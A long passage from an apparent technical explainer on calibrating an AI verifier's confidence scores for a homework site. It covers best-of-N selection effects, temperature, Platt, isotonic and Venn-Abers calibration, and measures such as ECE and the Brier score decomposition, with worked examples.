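With one sample per question, the verifier accepts a correct answer on 46% of questions and a wrong one on 5.4%. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability 0.46/0.514, or 89%. If the site instead draws 16 samples and returns one accepted answer at random, only 61% of the returned answers are correct. Still displaying "89%" would greatly overstate the chance that a returned answer is correct.

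| Samples per question | Questions that get an answer | Returned answers that are to hard questions | Returned answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 70% | 28% | 76% |
| 16 | 93% | 46% | 61% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 58% |

The accuracy of accepted answers to any one question has not changed. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted. Iyengar shows that, with independent samples, the chance of returning a correct answer to a question is

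(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N samples, and a/s is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. The ratio a/s is 99% for easy questions and 17% for hard ones, and does not depend on N.

The fall from 89% to 61% comes entirely from the mix of questions. With one sample, the verifier usually rejects the answer to a hard question and the site shows nothing. With 16 samples, the verifier has many more chances to accept a wrong answer, and the site answers 87% of the hard questions. Drawing more samples raises the share of all questions that get a correct answer from 46% to 57%, but it makes a displayed answer less likely to be correct.

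Zhuang and colleagues prove a similar result for verifiers that score each answer and keep the highest-scoring one. An answer with score s is kept only if all the others score lower, which happens more often on hard questions because their answers tend to score lower. As the number of answers N grows, a larger share of the kept answers with score s therefore come from hard questions. For a given question difficulty and score, being kept gives no further information about whether the answer is correct.

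The proof assumes that samples are independent, that answers to easier questions score higher, and that when two answers have the same score, the one to the easier question is at least as likely to be correct. The last assumption fits the data. Answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct 75.6% of the time when the rival answers had low scores, and 98.3% of the time when the rivals had high scores.

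### Measurements on best-of-N

Zhuang and colleagues also measured the effect. When a verifier gave single answers 80% to 90% confidence, 92% of them were correct, but when the same verifier gave that confidence to winners from 32 candidates, only 78% were correct. They then calibrated many verifiers on single answers and applied those calibrations to best-of-16. The winners' confidence was too high in 111 of 113 combinations of generator and verifier. The gap grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

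The GSM8K experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* is close to the worked example. It takes a perfect verifier and flips 10% of its verdicts. Since 20.9% of single attempts are correct, a single accepted answer would be correct about 70% of the time. Best-of-32 reached 53.1% with this noisy verifier, compared with 77.2% with the perfect one.

Balaji chose acceptance thresholds using single GSM8K answers and then applied them to the best of 32 answers. The error rate among accepted answers was 12% to 52% above the target in three of four combinations of language model and verifier, and about 30% below it in the fourth. These figures are rough, because only 3% to 14% of the repeated splits had enough evidence to set a threshold.

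Kim and colleagues evaluate the confidence attached to the winning answer using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. On MATH, the score worsened by 27% between best-of-4 and best-of-64 for a small verifier that scored each answer separately, even though the winning answers became slightly more accurate. The score barely changed for a larger process reward model or for their own verifiers, which read all the candidates together.

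### Fitting on the answers actually returned

The solution is to run the whole procedure on the calibration questions and fit the map to the answers it returns. For each question, the site draws its usual 16 samples, uses the verifier to select one, and labels only that one. In the worked example, the map would then assign accepted answers a confidence of 61% instead of 89%.

That figure is right on average, but it combines answers that are 99% likely to be correct with answers that are only 17% likely. The rejected candidates can help separate them. The verifier accepts about 15 of the 16 samples on an easy question and about 2 on a hard one, so the number accepted is nearly enough to tell whether a question is easy or hard.

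Zhuang and colleagues use this idea by giving their map the winner's score, the candidates' average score and N. On datasets that the verifiers had not trained on, calibration on single answers had overstated the winners' confidence by 0.8 to 14.6 points. With the new map, confidence was on average between 1.2 points too low and 0.3 points too high. Maps fitted on one collection of questions and applied to another were still overconfident by up to 6.1 points, so the calibration questions need to resemble the site's own.

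If grading is automatic, the site can label all the samples once and then repeat the selection for different values of N. This avoids generating new samples for each N, but the repeated selections use the same questions and so add little independent evidence.

### How many labels are enough

Suppose n independent answers fall within a narrow range of scores and a share p of them are correct. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side. If 70% are correct, 100 labels give an interval of plus or minus 9 percentage points, 400 labels give 4.5 and 1,600 give 2.2. Achieving the same precision in each of ten ranges with equal numbers of answers takes ten times as many labels.

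Labelling more answers to the same question reduces uncertainty much less than labelling answers to new questions. Suppose the site labels 16 single samples for each of 100 questions from the worked example and estimates the language model's overall accuracy. Treating the 1,600 labels as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The real standard error is 4.4 points, about what 126 answers to different questions would give. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which questions were drawn. The site can estimate the standard error correctly by resampling questions with replacement, keeping each question's 16 answers together, and taking the standard deviation of the recomputed accuracies.

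Labels are scarcest when an expert has to grade every answer. Balaji studied this situation with 67 to 158 calibration problems per language model. With so few problems, the site should label one returned answer per question and fit a curve with one or two adjustable numbers, since a more flexible curve would fit the noise. It could also show students two or three broad levels of confidence instead of a percentage.

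The site can also use scores to choose which answers to label. If it only needs to decide whether to show answers with mid-range scores, it can label more of those. As long as the choice depends only on the score, this doesn't bias the share of correct answers at a given score. But it changes the overall share of correct answers in the sample, so the site has to weight the answers back to their normal frequencies when estimating the base rate.

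A short run of correct answers is weak evidence of a low error rate. If 22 independent answers are all correct, the site can be 90% confident only that the error rate is below 10%. Balaji's standard procedure tests up to 20 thresholds on the same data, which makes an error-free run more likely to occur by chance, so it needs at least 51 accepted answers without an error to support the same claim.

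## Fitting the conversion with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression

Suppose the homework site runs its whole procedure on 1,000 questions, and a teacher labels the answer the site would have shown for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the verifier produces only five different energies, with 200 answers at each.

| Energy | Correct answers out of 200 | Share correct | Plain sigmoid, σ(−energy) |
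|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 188 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 168 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The last column uses no labels. Its values are too high for the two lowest energies and far too low for the other three. It predicts 500 correct answers in total, but there are 640.

A calibration map is a function, fitted to the labels, that turns the energy into a probability. Researchers call this correction post-hoc because it leaves the trained verifier unchanged. The three most common maps differ in what they assume about the error. Temperature scaling assumes that only the scale is wrong. Platt scaling also allows for an offset shared by every question. Isotonic regression assumes only that a lower energy never means a lower chance of being correct.

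### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every energy by one positive number T before applying σ:

p = σ(−E/T).

A value of T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the method popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They knew of no earlier use for calibration, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox, who used the same fit in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. Calibrated probabilities should give a fitted T of 1. If T is above 1, the probabilities "vary too much", in Cox's words.

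The usual way to choose T is to minimise the log loss (the average cross-entropy per answer) on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this loss is convex in 1/T, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that is easy to check by hand. Add up −E over the correct answers:

4·188 + 2·160 + 0·168 − 2·90 − 4·34 = 756.

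At the right T, the fitted probabilities give the same total, so Σ(−E)p over all 1,000 answers also equals 756. This sum is too high at T = 1 (1,076) and too low at T = 3 (595). Bisection tries the midpoint and keeps the half of the range that must contain the solution. T = 2 gives 794, T = 2.5 gives 683 and T = 2.25 gives 736, and a few more steps lead to T = 2.16.

The fitted probabilities, from lowest to highest energy, are 0.86, 0.72, 0.50, 0.28 and 0.14. The fit lowers the log loss from 0.641 to 0.536, but all five probabilities are now below the true share of correct answers, including the two that were too high before.

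No temperature can bring the group at energy 0 nearer to its true 0.84, because zero divided by any T is still zero and σ(0) is 0.50. The energies in the example are also symmetric around zero, which keeps the average probability at 0.50 for every T, although 64% of the answers are correct. Fitting T can only reduce the error at some energies by increasing it at others. The fitted T raises the probabilities at energies 2 and 4, where they were much too low, but lowers them too far at −4 and −2.

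Temperature scaling suits a verifier for which a score of zero already means that an answer is as likely to be right as wrong. A classifier trained with cross-entropy may come close to this, but training a verifier on pairs does not ensure it.

The kind of network used to test temperature scaling also helps explain its good reputation. Guo and colleagues tested it mostly on image classifiers with many classes, all trained with cross-entropy. On one network with 100 classes, it cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out almost equal, which suggests that these networks mainly had the wrong scale. Their results are good evidence about that kind of error but provide little evidence about a verifier with an arbitrary zero.

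The fit can also fail on a small calibration set. If every answer with a negative energy is correct and every answer with a positive energy is wrong, a smaller T always lowers the loss. The best value is then zero, which gives every new answer a probability of 0 or 1. This could easily happen with 20 labels and a good verifier. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring T to be at least 1, so that the fit cannot increase the verifier's confidence, or adding a small penalty to the loss.

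### Why temperature scaling can reorder examples when there are many classes

Dividing by T never changes the order of a verifier's scores, so AUROC stays the same.

This is not true of a classifier that chooses among many classes. Temperature scaling then divides each class's logit by T and applies a softmax, and the confidence is the probability of the top class. For example, a classifier with ten classes might score two images. On image A, the top logit is 1 above the second-highest and 10 above the other eight. On image B, the top logit is 4 above each of the other nine.

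| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Image B | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Both images keep their predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that guarantees this. But the order of the two images by confidence has reversed, so a system that answers only for the image it is more confident about would answer B before the correction and A after it. The higher temperature lowers B's confidence more because B has nine competing classes that all gain probability, while A has only one that matters.

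The same effect would occur if a site applied a softmax to the energies of its 16 candidates and used the winning candidate's probability as its confidence. Changing the temperature would then change which questions get the highest confidence, even though the same candidate would win on each question.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a second number. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores have no fixed range. The formula is

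p = σ(−aE + b),

which is ordinary logistic regression with the energy as its only input. The slope a does the work of 1/T, and the intercept b raises or lowers the log-odds of every answer by the same amount.

The fit again minimises the log loss, but now it has to match two totals. Σ(−E)p must equal 756, as before, and the probabilities must add up to 640, the number of correct answers. The solution is a slope of about 0.53 and an intercept of about 0.87. This is equivalent to σ(−(E − 1.62)/1.87), so the fit moves the 50% point from energy 0 to energy 1.62 and then divides by a temperature of 1.87.

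The probabilities are 0.95, 0.87, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.22, and the log loss is 0.478. Most of the remaining error is in the middle. At energy 0 the curve gives 0.70 but 84% of the answers are correct, and at −2 it gives 0.87 but 80% are correct. The gap at 0 is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Platt scaling assumes that each increase of 2 in energy lowers the log-odds by the same amount, here 1.07. In the data, the log-odds barely change between −2 and 0 and then fall by 1.86 between 0 and 2. More labels would make the estimates of a and b more precise but wouldn't remove this gap, because a straight line in log-odds can't fit that pattern.

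The intercept is also the same for every question, so it can correct an offset shared by all questions but not one that varies between them.

Some verifiers return a probability p between 0 and 1 instead of an energy. The site should convert p back into log-odds before fitting. If it uses p directly, as σ(αp + β), no choice of α and β gives back p, so the correction must make an already calibrated verifier worse. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of calibration methods, that the widely used library scikit-learn fits Platt scaling to probabilities in this way. They tested both versions, and log-odds did better on all three of their collections of two-class problems.

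On small sets, Platt scaling has the same weakness as temperature scaling. If some cut-off separates all the correct answers from all the wrong ones, the slope grows without limit. Platt's original version dealt with overfitting by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with values slightly below 1 and slightly above 0, which keeps the slope finite.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression does not assume a formula for the curve. Among all maps that never give a lower probability to a lower energy, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this map by merging groups that are in the wrong order:

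1. Put answers with the same energy into one group and compute the share correct in each. From the highest energy to the lowest, the shares are 0.17, 0.45, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.94.
2. Look for neighbouring groups where the share falls when it should rise. Here 0.84 comes before 0.80.
3. Merge those two groups and give both the share of the merged group, (168 + 160)/400 = 0.82.
4. Check the order again, and keep merging until nothing is out of order. The shares are now 0.17, 0.45, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.94, so the algorithm stops.

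The check in step 4 matters because a merge can put another pair of groups out of order. If only 162 of the answers at energy −4 had been correct, their share would be 0.81, below the merged group's 0.82. The algorithm would then merge all three groups and give each 490/600, or about 0.82.

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, uses the same algorithm to predict the results of sports matches, and shows that the group average minimises both the log loss and the squared error. The paper draws straight lines between neighbouring groups to assign values to scores missing from the data. On the homework site, an energy of −3 would get 0.88, halfway between 0.82 and 0.94. Any energy between −2 and 0 would get 0.82, and anything below −4 would get 0.94.

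Merging the groups at −2 and 0 is reasonable. Their shares differ by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.038, so two groups with the same true share would often differ by this much. If the dip were real, isotonic regression would still flatten it, because it cannot fit a curve that goes down and up again.

The merged answers now tie. When the site chooses among candidates, it should keep using the raw energy, which still ranks them.

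#### Ties, jumps and the ends of the curve

Real verifiers rarely give two answers the same score. When all the scores differ, each answer starts as its own group, with a share of correct answers of either 0 or 1, and the algorithm merges groups until they form a staircase. Some steps can be large, so without straight lines between the groups, two answers with almost equal energies could get confidences of 0.82 and 0.45.

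The ends of the staircase are the least reliable part. Suppose the answers with the best scores are correct 90% of the time. The single best-scoring answer in the calibration set will then probably be correct, and if it is, isotonic regression gives it a probability of exactly 1, because no answer with a better score can pull the average down. Every later answer with a better score also gets 1. Similarly, if the worst-scoring answer is wrong, it gets exactly 0. The site would then show some students an answer marked as certain based on very few labels, perhaps only one.

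Giving a single wrong answer a probability of 1 makes the log loss infinite. Yamasaki warns of this problem for estimates of 0, and it appears in the results of Berta and colleagues. In 832 experiments with older kinds of classifier, isotonic regression improved the average Brier score but raised the average log loss by 0.16, though with wide uncertainty. The Brier score is much less sensitive to such errors because one answer can add at most 1 to its sum.

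Isotonic regression also needs more labels than the other two methods. Suppose the site had only 50 labels, ten at each energy. The share correct at energy 2 would have a standard error of about 0.16. The Platt curve's standard error there would be about 0.10, because the curve is also fitted to the other 40 answers. The scikit-learn documentation advises against isotonic regression when there are far fewer than 1,000 calibration samples. For the homework site, these should be answers to 1,000 different questions.

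Grouping scores before fitting can smooth the steps in isotonic regression. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that rank products in online shops, where a score has no meaning outside a single list of search results. Its isotonic baseline puts the scores into bins, runs the regression on the bins and joins the results with straight lines. Binning reduces the influence of single labels, but the designer has to choose the bins.

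### Histogram binning, beta calibration and Venn-Abers prediction

Histogram binning splits the scores into ranges and sets each answer's confidence to the share of answers in its range that are correct. The ranges can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers. With one bin for each energy in the running example, an answer with energy 0 gets 0.84, while one with energy −2 gets 0.80 despite its better score. Isotonic regression instead chooses the ranges from the data and requires that the shares never fall as the score improves.

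Beta calibration starts from a probability q, which for an energy is σ(−E), and fits three numbers:

p = σ(a log q − b log(1 − q) + c).

When a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling. When they differ, the curve can be steep at one end and flat at the other. On the running data, the fit gives a = 0.82, b = 0.18 and c = 1.65. The small b flattens the curve among the good energies, where the data are also flatter, and the gap at energy 0 shrinks from 0.14 to 0.07.

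Venn-Abers prediction is a variation on isotonic regression that avoids its overconfident probabilities for the highest and lowest scores. For each new answer, it runs the regression twice, adding the answer to the calibration set first as wrong and then as correct. This gives two probabilities for the answer, p₀ and p₁, which are commonly combined as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). Suppose the best-scoring group holds eight answers, all correct, and 80% of the next group are correct. Isotonic regression gives a new answer in the top group a probability of 1. Venn-Abers gets p₀ = 8/9 and p₁ = 1, which combine to 0.90.

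Of p₀ and p₁, the one computed with the answer's true label is guaranteed to be calibrated, but the site doesn't know which one that is until it has graded the answer. The interval between them is not a margin of error. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) overstates the guarantee when it describes this interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability. At energy −4 in the running data, the interval runs from 0.935 to 0.940, while the ordinary 95% interval for 188 correct answers out of 200 extends about 0.03 on each side.

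The table compares the fits. Histogram binning would give the same values as the second column, and Venn-Abers differs from isotonic regression by less than 0.01 at each energy.

| Energy | Share correct | Plain sigmoid | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| −2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
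| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The isotonic column is closest to the observed shares, which was almost certain to happen because isotonic regression can copy them wherever they are in order. Checking whether the fit generalizes requires answers outside the calibration set.

### Large-scale comparisons of the methods

Manokhin and Grønhaug (January 2026) tested five calibration methods on 21 classifiers and 30 two-class datasets. The datasets were tables like those that banks and hospitals keep, and the classifiers ranged from logistic regression to recent neural networks. For each dataset, they split the rows into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They set aside some rows from the four training parts to fit the calibration methods.

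Venn-Abers prediction lowered the log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression raised it slightly, and the fifth method, a recent software package called Pearsonify, raised it a lot. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% on average, nearly as much as Venn-Abers (4.1%) and beta calibration (3.9%). This fits its problem with probabilities of 0 and 1, which the log loss penalizes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

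The average results look better than the typical ones. Beta calibration lowered the log loss in 67% of cases, Venn-Abers in 63% and Platt scaling in just under 50%. Platt scaling did well on average only because it greatly improved some badly calibrated classifiers. Calibration often made strong classifiers worse. It generally harmed CatBoost, one of the best performers without calibration, and helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple older method.

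Part of that harm may come from having less training data rather than from the calibration maps. The calibrated classifiers were trained on fewer rows because some had gone into the calibration set, and Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two effects. A site that collects new labels for a finished verifier loses no training data, so the study may overstate the harm calibration would do there. The study also did not test temperature scaling.

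Berta and colleagues included it and avoided the training problem by using stored predictions from trained models. Their benchmark has nearly 2,000 experiments, of which 1,159 have two classes. The table shows the average reduction in Brier score for several methods. A negative number means the method made the score worse.

| Method | Older classifiers, tables (832 experiments) | Recent classifiers, tables (314) | Image classifiers (13) |
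|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.028 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.034 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.011 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.032 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.030 |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.035 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.026 |

The gains on tabular data are tiny, and the 95% interval for each of these averages includes zero. The image classifiers gained about ten times as much because they started out much worse calibrated, but that result comes from only 13 experiments on three datasets. How miscalibrated the scores are at the start seems to matter more than which of the better methods one picks.

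Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others. For two classes, the three best were Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and Platt scaling with an added squared term. Platt scaling did worse in the January study. That may be because the January study applied it to probabilities, which also worked poorly here, but the January paper does not make clear which version it used.

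Both studies are indirect evidence for the homework site, because neither tested a language model or a verifier. Their classifiers mostly learned from labelled examples, so their zero point was probably roughly right from the start. A verifier trained on pairs could have a much larger zero-point error for Platt scaling to remove. In a more closely related setting, Park and colleagues found temperature scaling and other standard methods inadequate for process reward models, where a single curve may not fit every question.

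The way a classifier is trained can determine which calibration method works. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a smaller study, compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on five classifiers that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Isotonic regression was best on four of the five. Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the two worst classifiers but slightly harmed one that was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling failed on models trained with extra weight on the rarer class, because their predictions were clustered near 0 and 1. Such weighting also shifts the probabilities towards the rarer class, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

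### Choosing a method

The homework site should start by plotting the share of correct answers against the score, with an error bar of two standard errors on each point. If the plain probabilities already lie within the error bars and the bars are short, the site should probably leave the probabilities uncorrected. Both large comparisons include many cases where a correction made good probabilities slightly worse.

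Otherwise, the choice depends on how many labelled questions there are and on the shape of the error. The numbers here are rules of thumb, except for scikit-learn's advice about 1,000 samples.

- **Fewer than about 200 questions:** use Platt scaling on the energies or log-odds, with a small penalty on the slope. Temperature scaling is a good choice only if about half the answers with a score of zero are correct. If the labels are too few to check this, the way the verifier was trained is the best guide, and one trained on pairs needs the intercept.
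- **Between 200 and 1,000 questions:** Platt scaling is still a sensible default. Beta calibration is worth trying if the plot is clearly steeper at one end than at the other.
- **More than 1,000 questions:** if a smooth curve misses some groups by several standard errors, use isotonic regression or Venn-Abers prediction. Venn-Abers is the safer of the two when the site cares about its most confident answers, because it does not give a probability of exactly 1. If the smooth curve fits, extra labels are no reason to give it up.

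If two methods seem reasonable, the site can fit each one on four fifths of the calibration questions and compare their log loss on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been held out once.

None of these methods is suitable if better scores clearly go with fewer correct answers over part of the range. That pattern usually means the scores mix different kinds of questions or something is wrong with the labels. The site should find the cause before fitting a conversion.

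The running example has 1,000 questions, and at energy 0 the Platt curve differs from the observed fraction of correct answers by more than four standard errors. The dip in accuracy between energies 0 and −2 is small enough to be due to chance. By the rule, isotonic regression is therefore the better choice, and it gives the homework answer with energy −2 a probability of 0.82.

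## Testing whether the fitted probabilities are right

The homework answer's probability of 0.82 comes from a curve fitted to 1,000 questions. Testing that curve properly requires labelled answers to new questions, which the running example doesn't have. The figures below therefore show first how well each conversion fits the original 1,000 questions, and then how much that fit would probably change on new data.

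### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups answers with similar stated confidence and plots each group's share of correct answers (vertical axis) against its average confidence (horizontal axis). Calibrated confidences lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the answers were correct more often than stated (underconfidence), and a point below it means overconfidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the common version with bars, where a line on each bar marks the gap between the average confidence and the share correct.

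Each point also needs an error bar of about two standard errors. Here are the points for the Platt curve.

| Energy | Confidence | Share correct, with error bar | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.95 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | On the diagonal, within error |
| −2 | 0.87 | 0.80 ± 0.06 | Below |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | Above |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 ± 0.07 | On the diagonal |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.05 | On the diagonal, within error |

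The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents, because a large gap at a confidence the site almost never gives matters much less than a small gap at one it gives every day.

### ECE, the Brier score and log loss

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

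where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. With one bin per energy, the plain sigmoid's five gaps are 0.04, 0.08, 0.34, 0.33 and 0.15, and their average is 0.19.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. With p as the confidence and y as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they are the averages over all answers of

(p − y)² and −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, but log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.3 to the log loss sum. At confidence 0.999, it adds 0.998 and 6.9. Log loss is the better measure if a single "99.9%" on a wrong solution would do harm, but a few such answers can dominate the total.

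| Conversion | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 0.189 | 0.199 | 0.641 | 0.828 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.536 | 0.828 |
| Platt scaling | 0.054 | 0.153 | 0.478 | 0.828 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.148 | 0.463 | 0.832 |
| Always 0.64 | 0.000 | 0.230 | 0.653 | 0.500 |

Isotonic regression has an ECE of zero because it sets each group's confidence to the share of correct answers in that group, and ECE measures the gap between those two numbers. It would get zero on any calibration set, however small or noisy. On 1,000 new questions with the same underlying accuracy at each energy, its ECE would typically be about 0.03, because both the fitted shares and the new ones contain sampling error. Platt scaling's ECE would rise only slightly, to about 0.06, because most of its error comes from its curve having the wrong shape. Isotonic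 regression would probably still have the lower ECE, but the gap would be much smaller than in the table.

A site that can't set aside a separate test set can use cross-fitting. It fits the map on half the questions and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves, so every answer gets a confidence from a map fitted without its label.

### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts:

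Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Let the site use K different confidences. It gives confidence p_k to n_k of its n answers, a share o_k of those are correct, and the base rate is ō. The parts are then

- reliability = Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − p_k)², the average squared distance from the diagonal, so lower is better despite the name;
- resolution = Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − ō)², which is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels;
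- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the base rate.

| Conversion | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 0.0513 | 0.0825 | 0.2304 | 0.1992 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0314 | 0.0825 | 0.2304 | 0.1793 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0053 | 0.0825 | 0.2304 | 0.1532 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0000 | 0.0824 | 0.2304 | 0.1480 |

A strictly increasing map changes only the reliability. It relabels the five groups without moving answers between them, so their accuracies still differ by the same amount. Isotonic regression can also merge groups, which can only lower the resolution, though the loss here is tiny. Its AUROC rises slightly because the two merged groups were in the wrong order and are now tied. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert likewise say of weather forecasts that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability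 but can't improve resolution.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to compute the parts. The method replaces each confidence with the share correct in its group and recomputes the Brier score, which gives 0.1479 for the running data. The reliability is the original score minus the recomputed score, so for the plain sigmoid it is 0.1992 − 0.1479 = 0.0513. The resolution is the score for always answering 0.64 minus the recomputed score, or 0.2304 − 0.1479 = 0.0825. The same subtractions work for other scores. With log loss, the reliability is 0.178 for the plain sigmoid and 0.016 for the Platt curve.

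This also shows that the site has little left to gain from better calibration. No function of these five energies can bring the Brier score on these answers below 0.1479, and Platt scaling is already within 0.0053 of that. Any large improvement would have to come from a better verifier. Even 0.1479 is slightly optimistic, because the same answers were used for recalibration and scoring. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out that this makes the achievable score look better than it is.

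The problem becomes extreme if every answer has its own score and forms its own group. Each group's share of correct answers is then 0 or 1, the recalibrated Brier score is zero, and even random scores appear to have perfect resolution. Wider groups avoid this, but the confidences within a group then differ, so Murphy's three parts add up to slightly more or less than the Brier score. Siegert's subtractions still add up exactly and include this difference in the reliability.

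### How ECE misleads

Choosing bins is easy with the five energies. But most verifiers give nearly every answer a different score, so someone has to decide where the bins begin and end, and that decision can change the result.

| Conversion | ECE, five bins | Two bins, below 0.5 and from 0.5 up | One bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
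| Platt scaling | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

With two bins, temperature scaling appears not to improve calibration. The plain sigmoid is overconfident at energies −4 and −2 and underconfident at 0, and these errors partly cancel when all three groups share a bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide errors in this way. ECE also depends on how the bin edges are handled. The plain sigmoid gives 200 answers a confidence of exactly 0.5, and moving those answers to the lower bin raises its ECE back to 0.189.

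This also happens with real models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and found that ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated a few values, such as 95 and 100, so small changes to the bin edges moved many answers into different bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the answers to 1,000 questions equally among 11 bins, because equal-width bins can be nearly empty at the extremes. This makes each bin's share more stable, but errors can still cancel, and answers with the same confidence may have to be split arbitrarily between bins.

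Small test sets inflate ECE. The share of correct answers in a bin almost never equals the true probability, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, errors in different bins can't cancel. Even if the five confidences were exactly right, ECE would average about 0.02 on 1,000 new answers and about 0.07 on 100, so an ECE of 0.05 from 100 answers is no evidence of miscalibration. To estimate how much ECE to expect from chance alone, the site can randomly relabel each answer in its own data as correct with probability equal to its stated confidence, recompute ECE, and repeat this a few hundred times.

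The "Always 0.64" row shows that a constant forecast can still get a perfect ECE. In the comparison by Manokhin and Grønhaug, a predictor that always gave the base rate had the best average rank on a calibration measure related to ECE. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a less obvious example, simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each and setting every answer's confidence to its question's success rate. ECE is perfect, and AUROC is 0.83 because answers to easy questions outrank answers to hard ones. But all ten answers to a question tie, so these confidences would be useless for choosing among them. The homework site can detect this problem by also computing AUROC within each question.

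### Smoothed calibration error

ECE without bins has a different problem, which is that tiny changes in confidence can change it a lot. Suppose the site replaces the constant 0.64 with 0.642, 0.641, 0.640, 0.639 and 0.638, from the best energy to the worst. Students wouldn't notice the difference. But ECE now compares each energy's confidence with the share correct at that energy, and the two are far apart, so the exact ECE rises from 0 to 0.26.

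*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) addresses both problems by averaging over nearby confidences. At each point on the confidence scale, it takes a weighted average of outcome minus confidence, using a bell curve to give more weight to answers with confidences close to that point. The curve is reflected at 0 and 1 so that the ends of the scale don't distort the result. The method then averages the absolute values of these smoothed differences.

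The width of the bell curve still matters because a very narrow curve picks up noise, while a very wide one lets opposite errors cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran's method chooses the width automatically by searching for one that equals the smoothed error it produces, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. For the confidences between 0.638 and 0.642, the result is about 0.02, which is much closer to the size of the change the site made.

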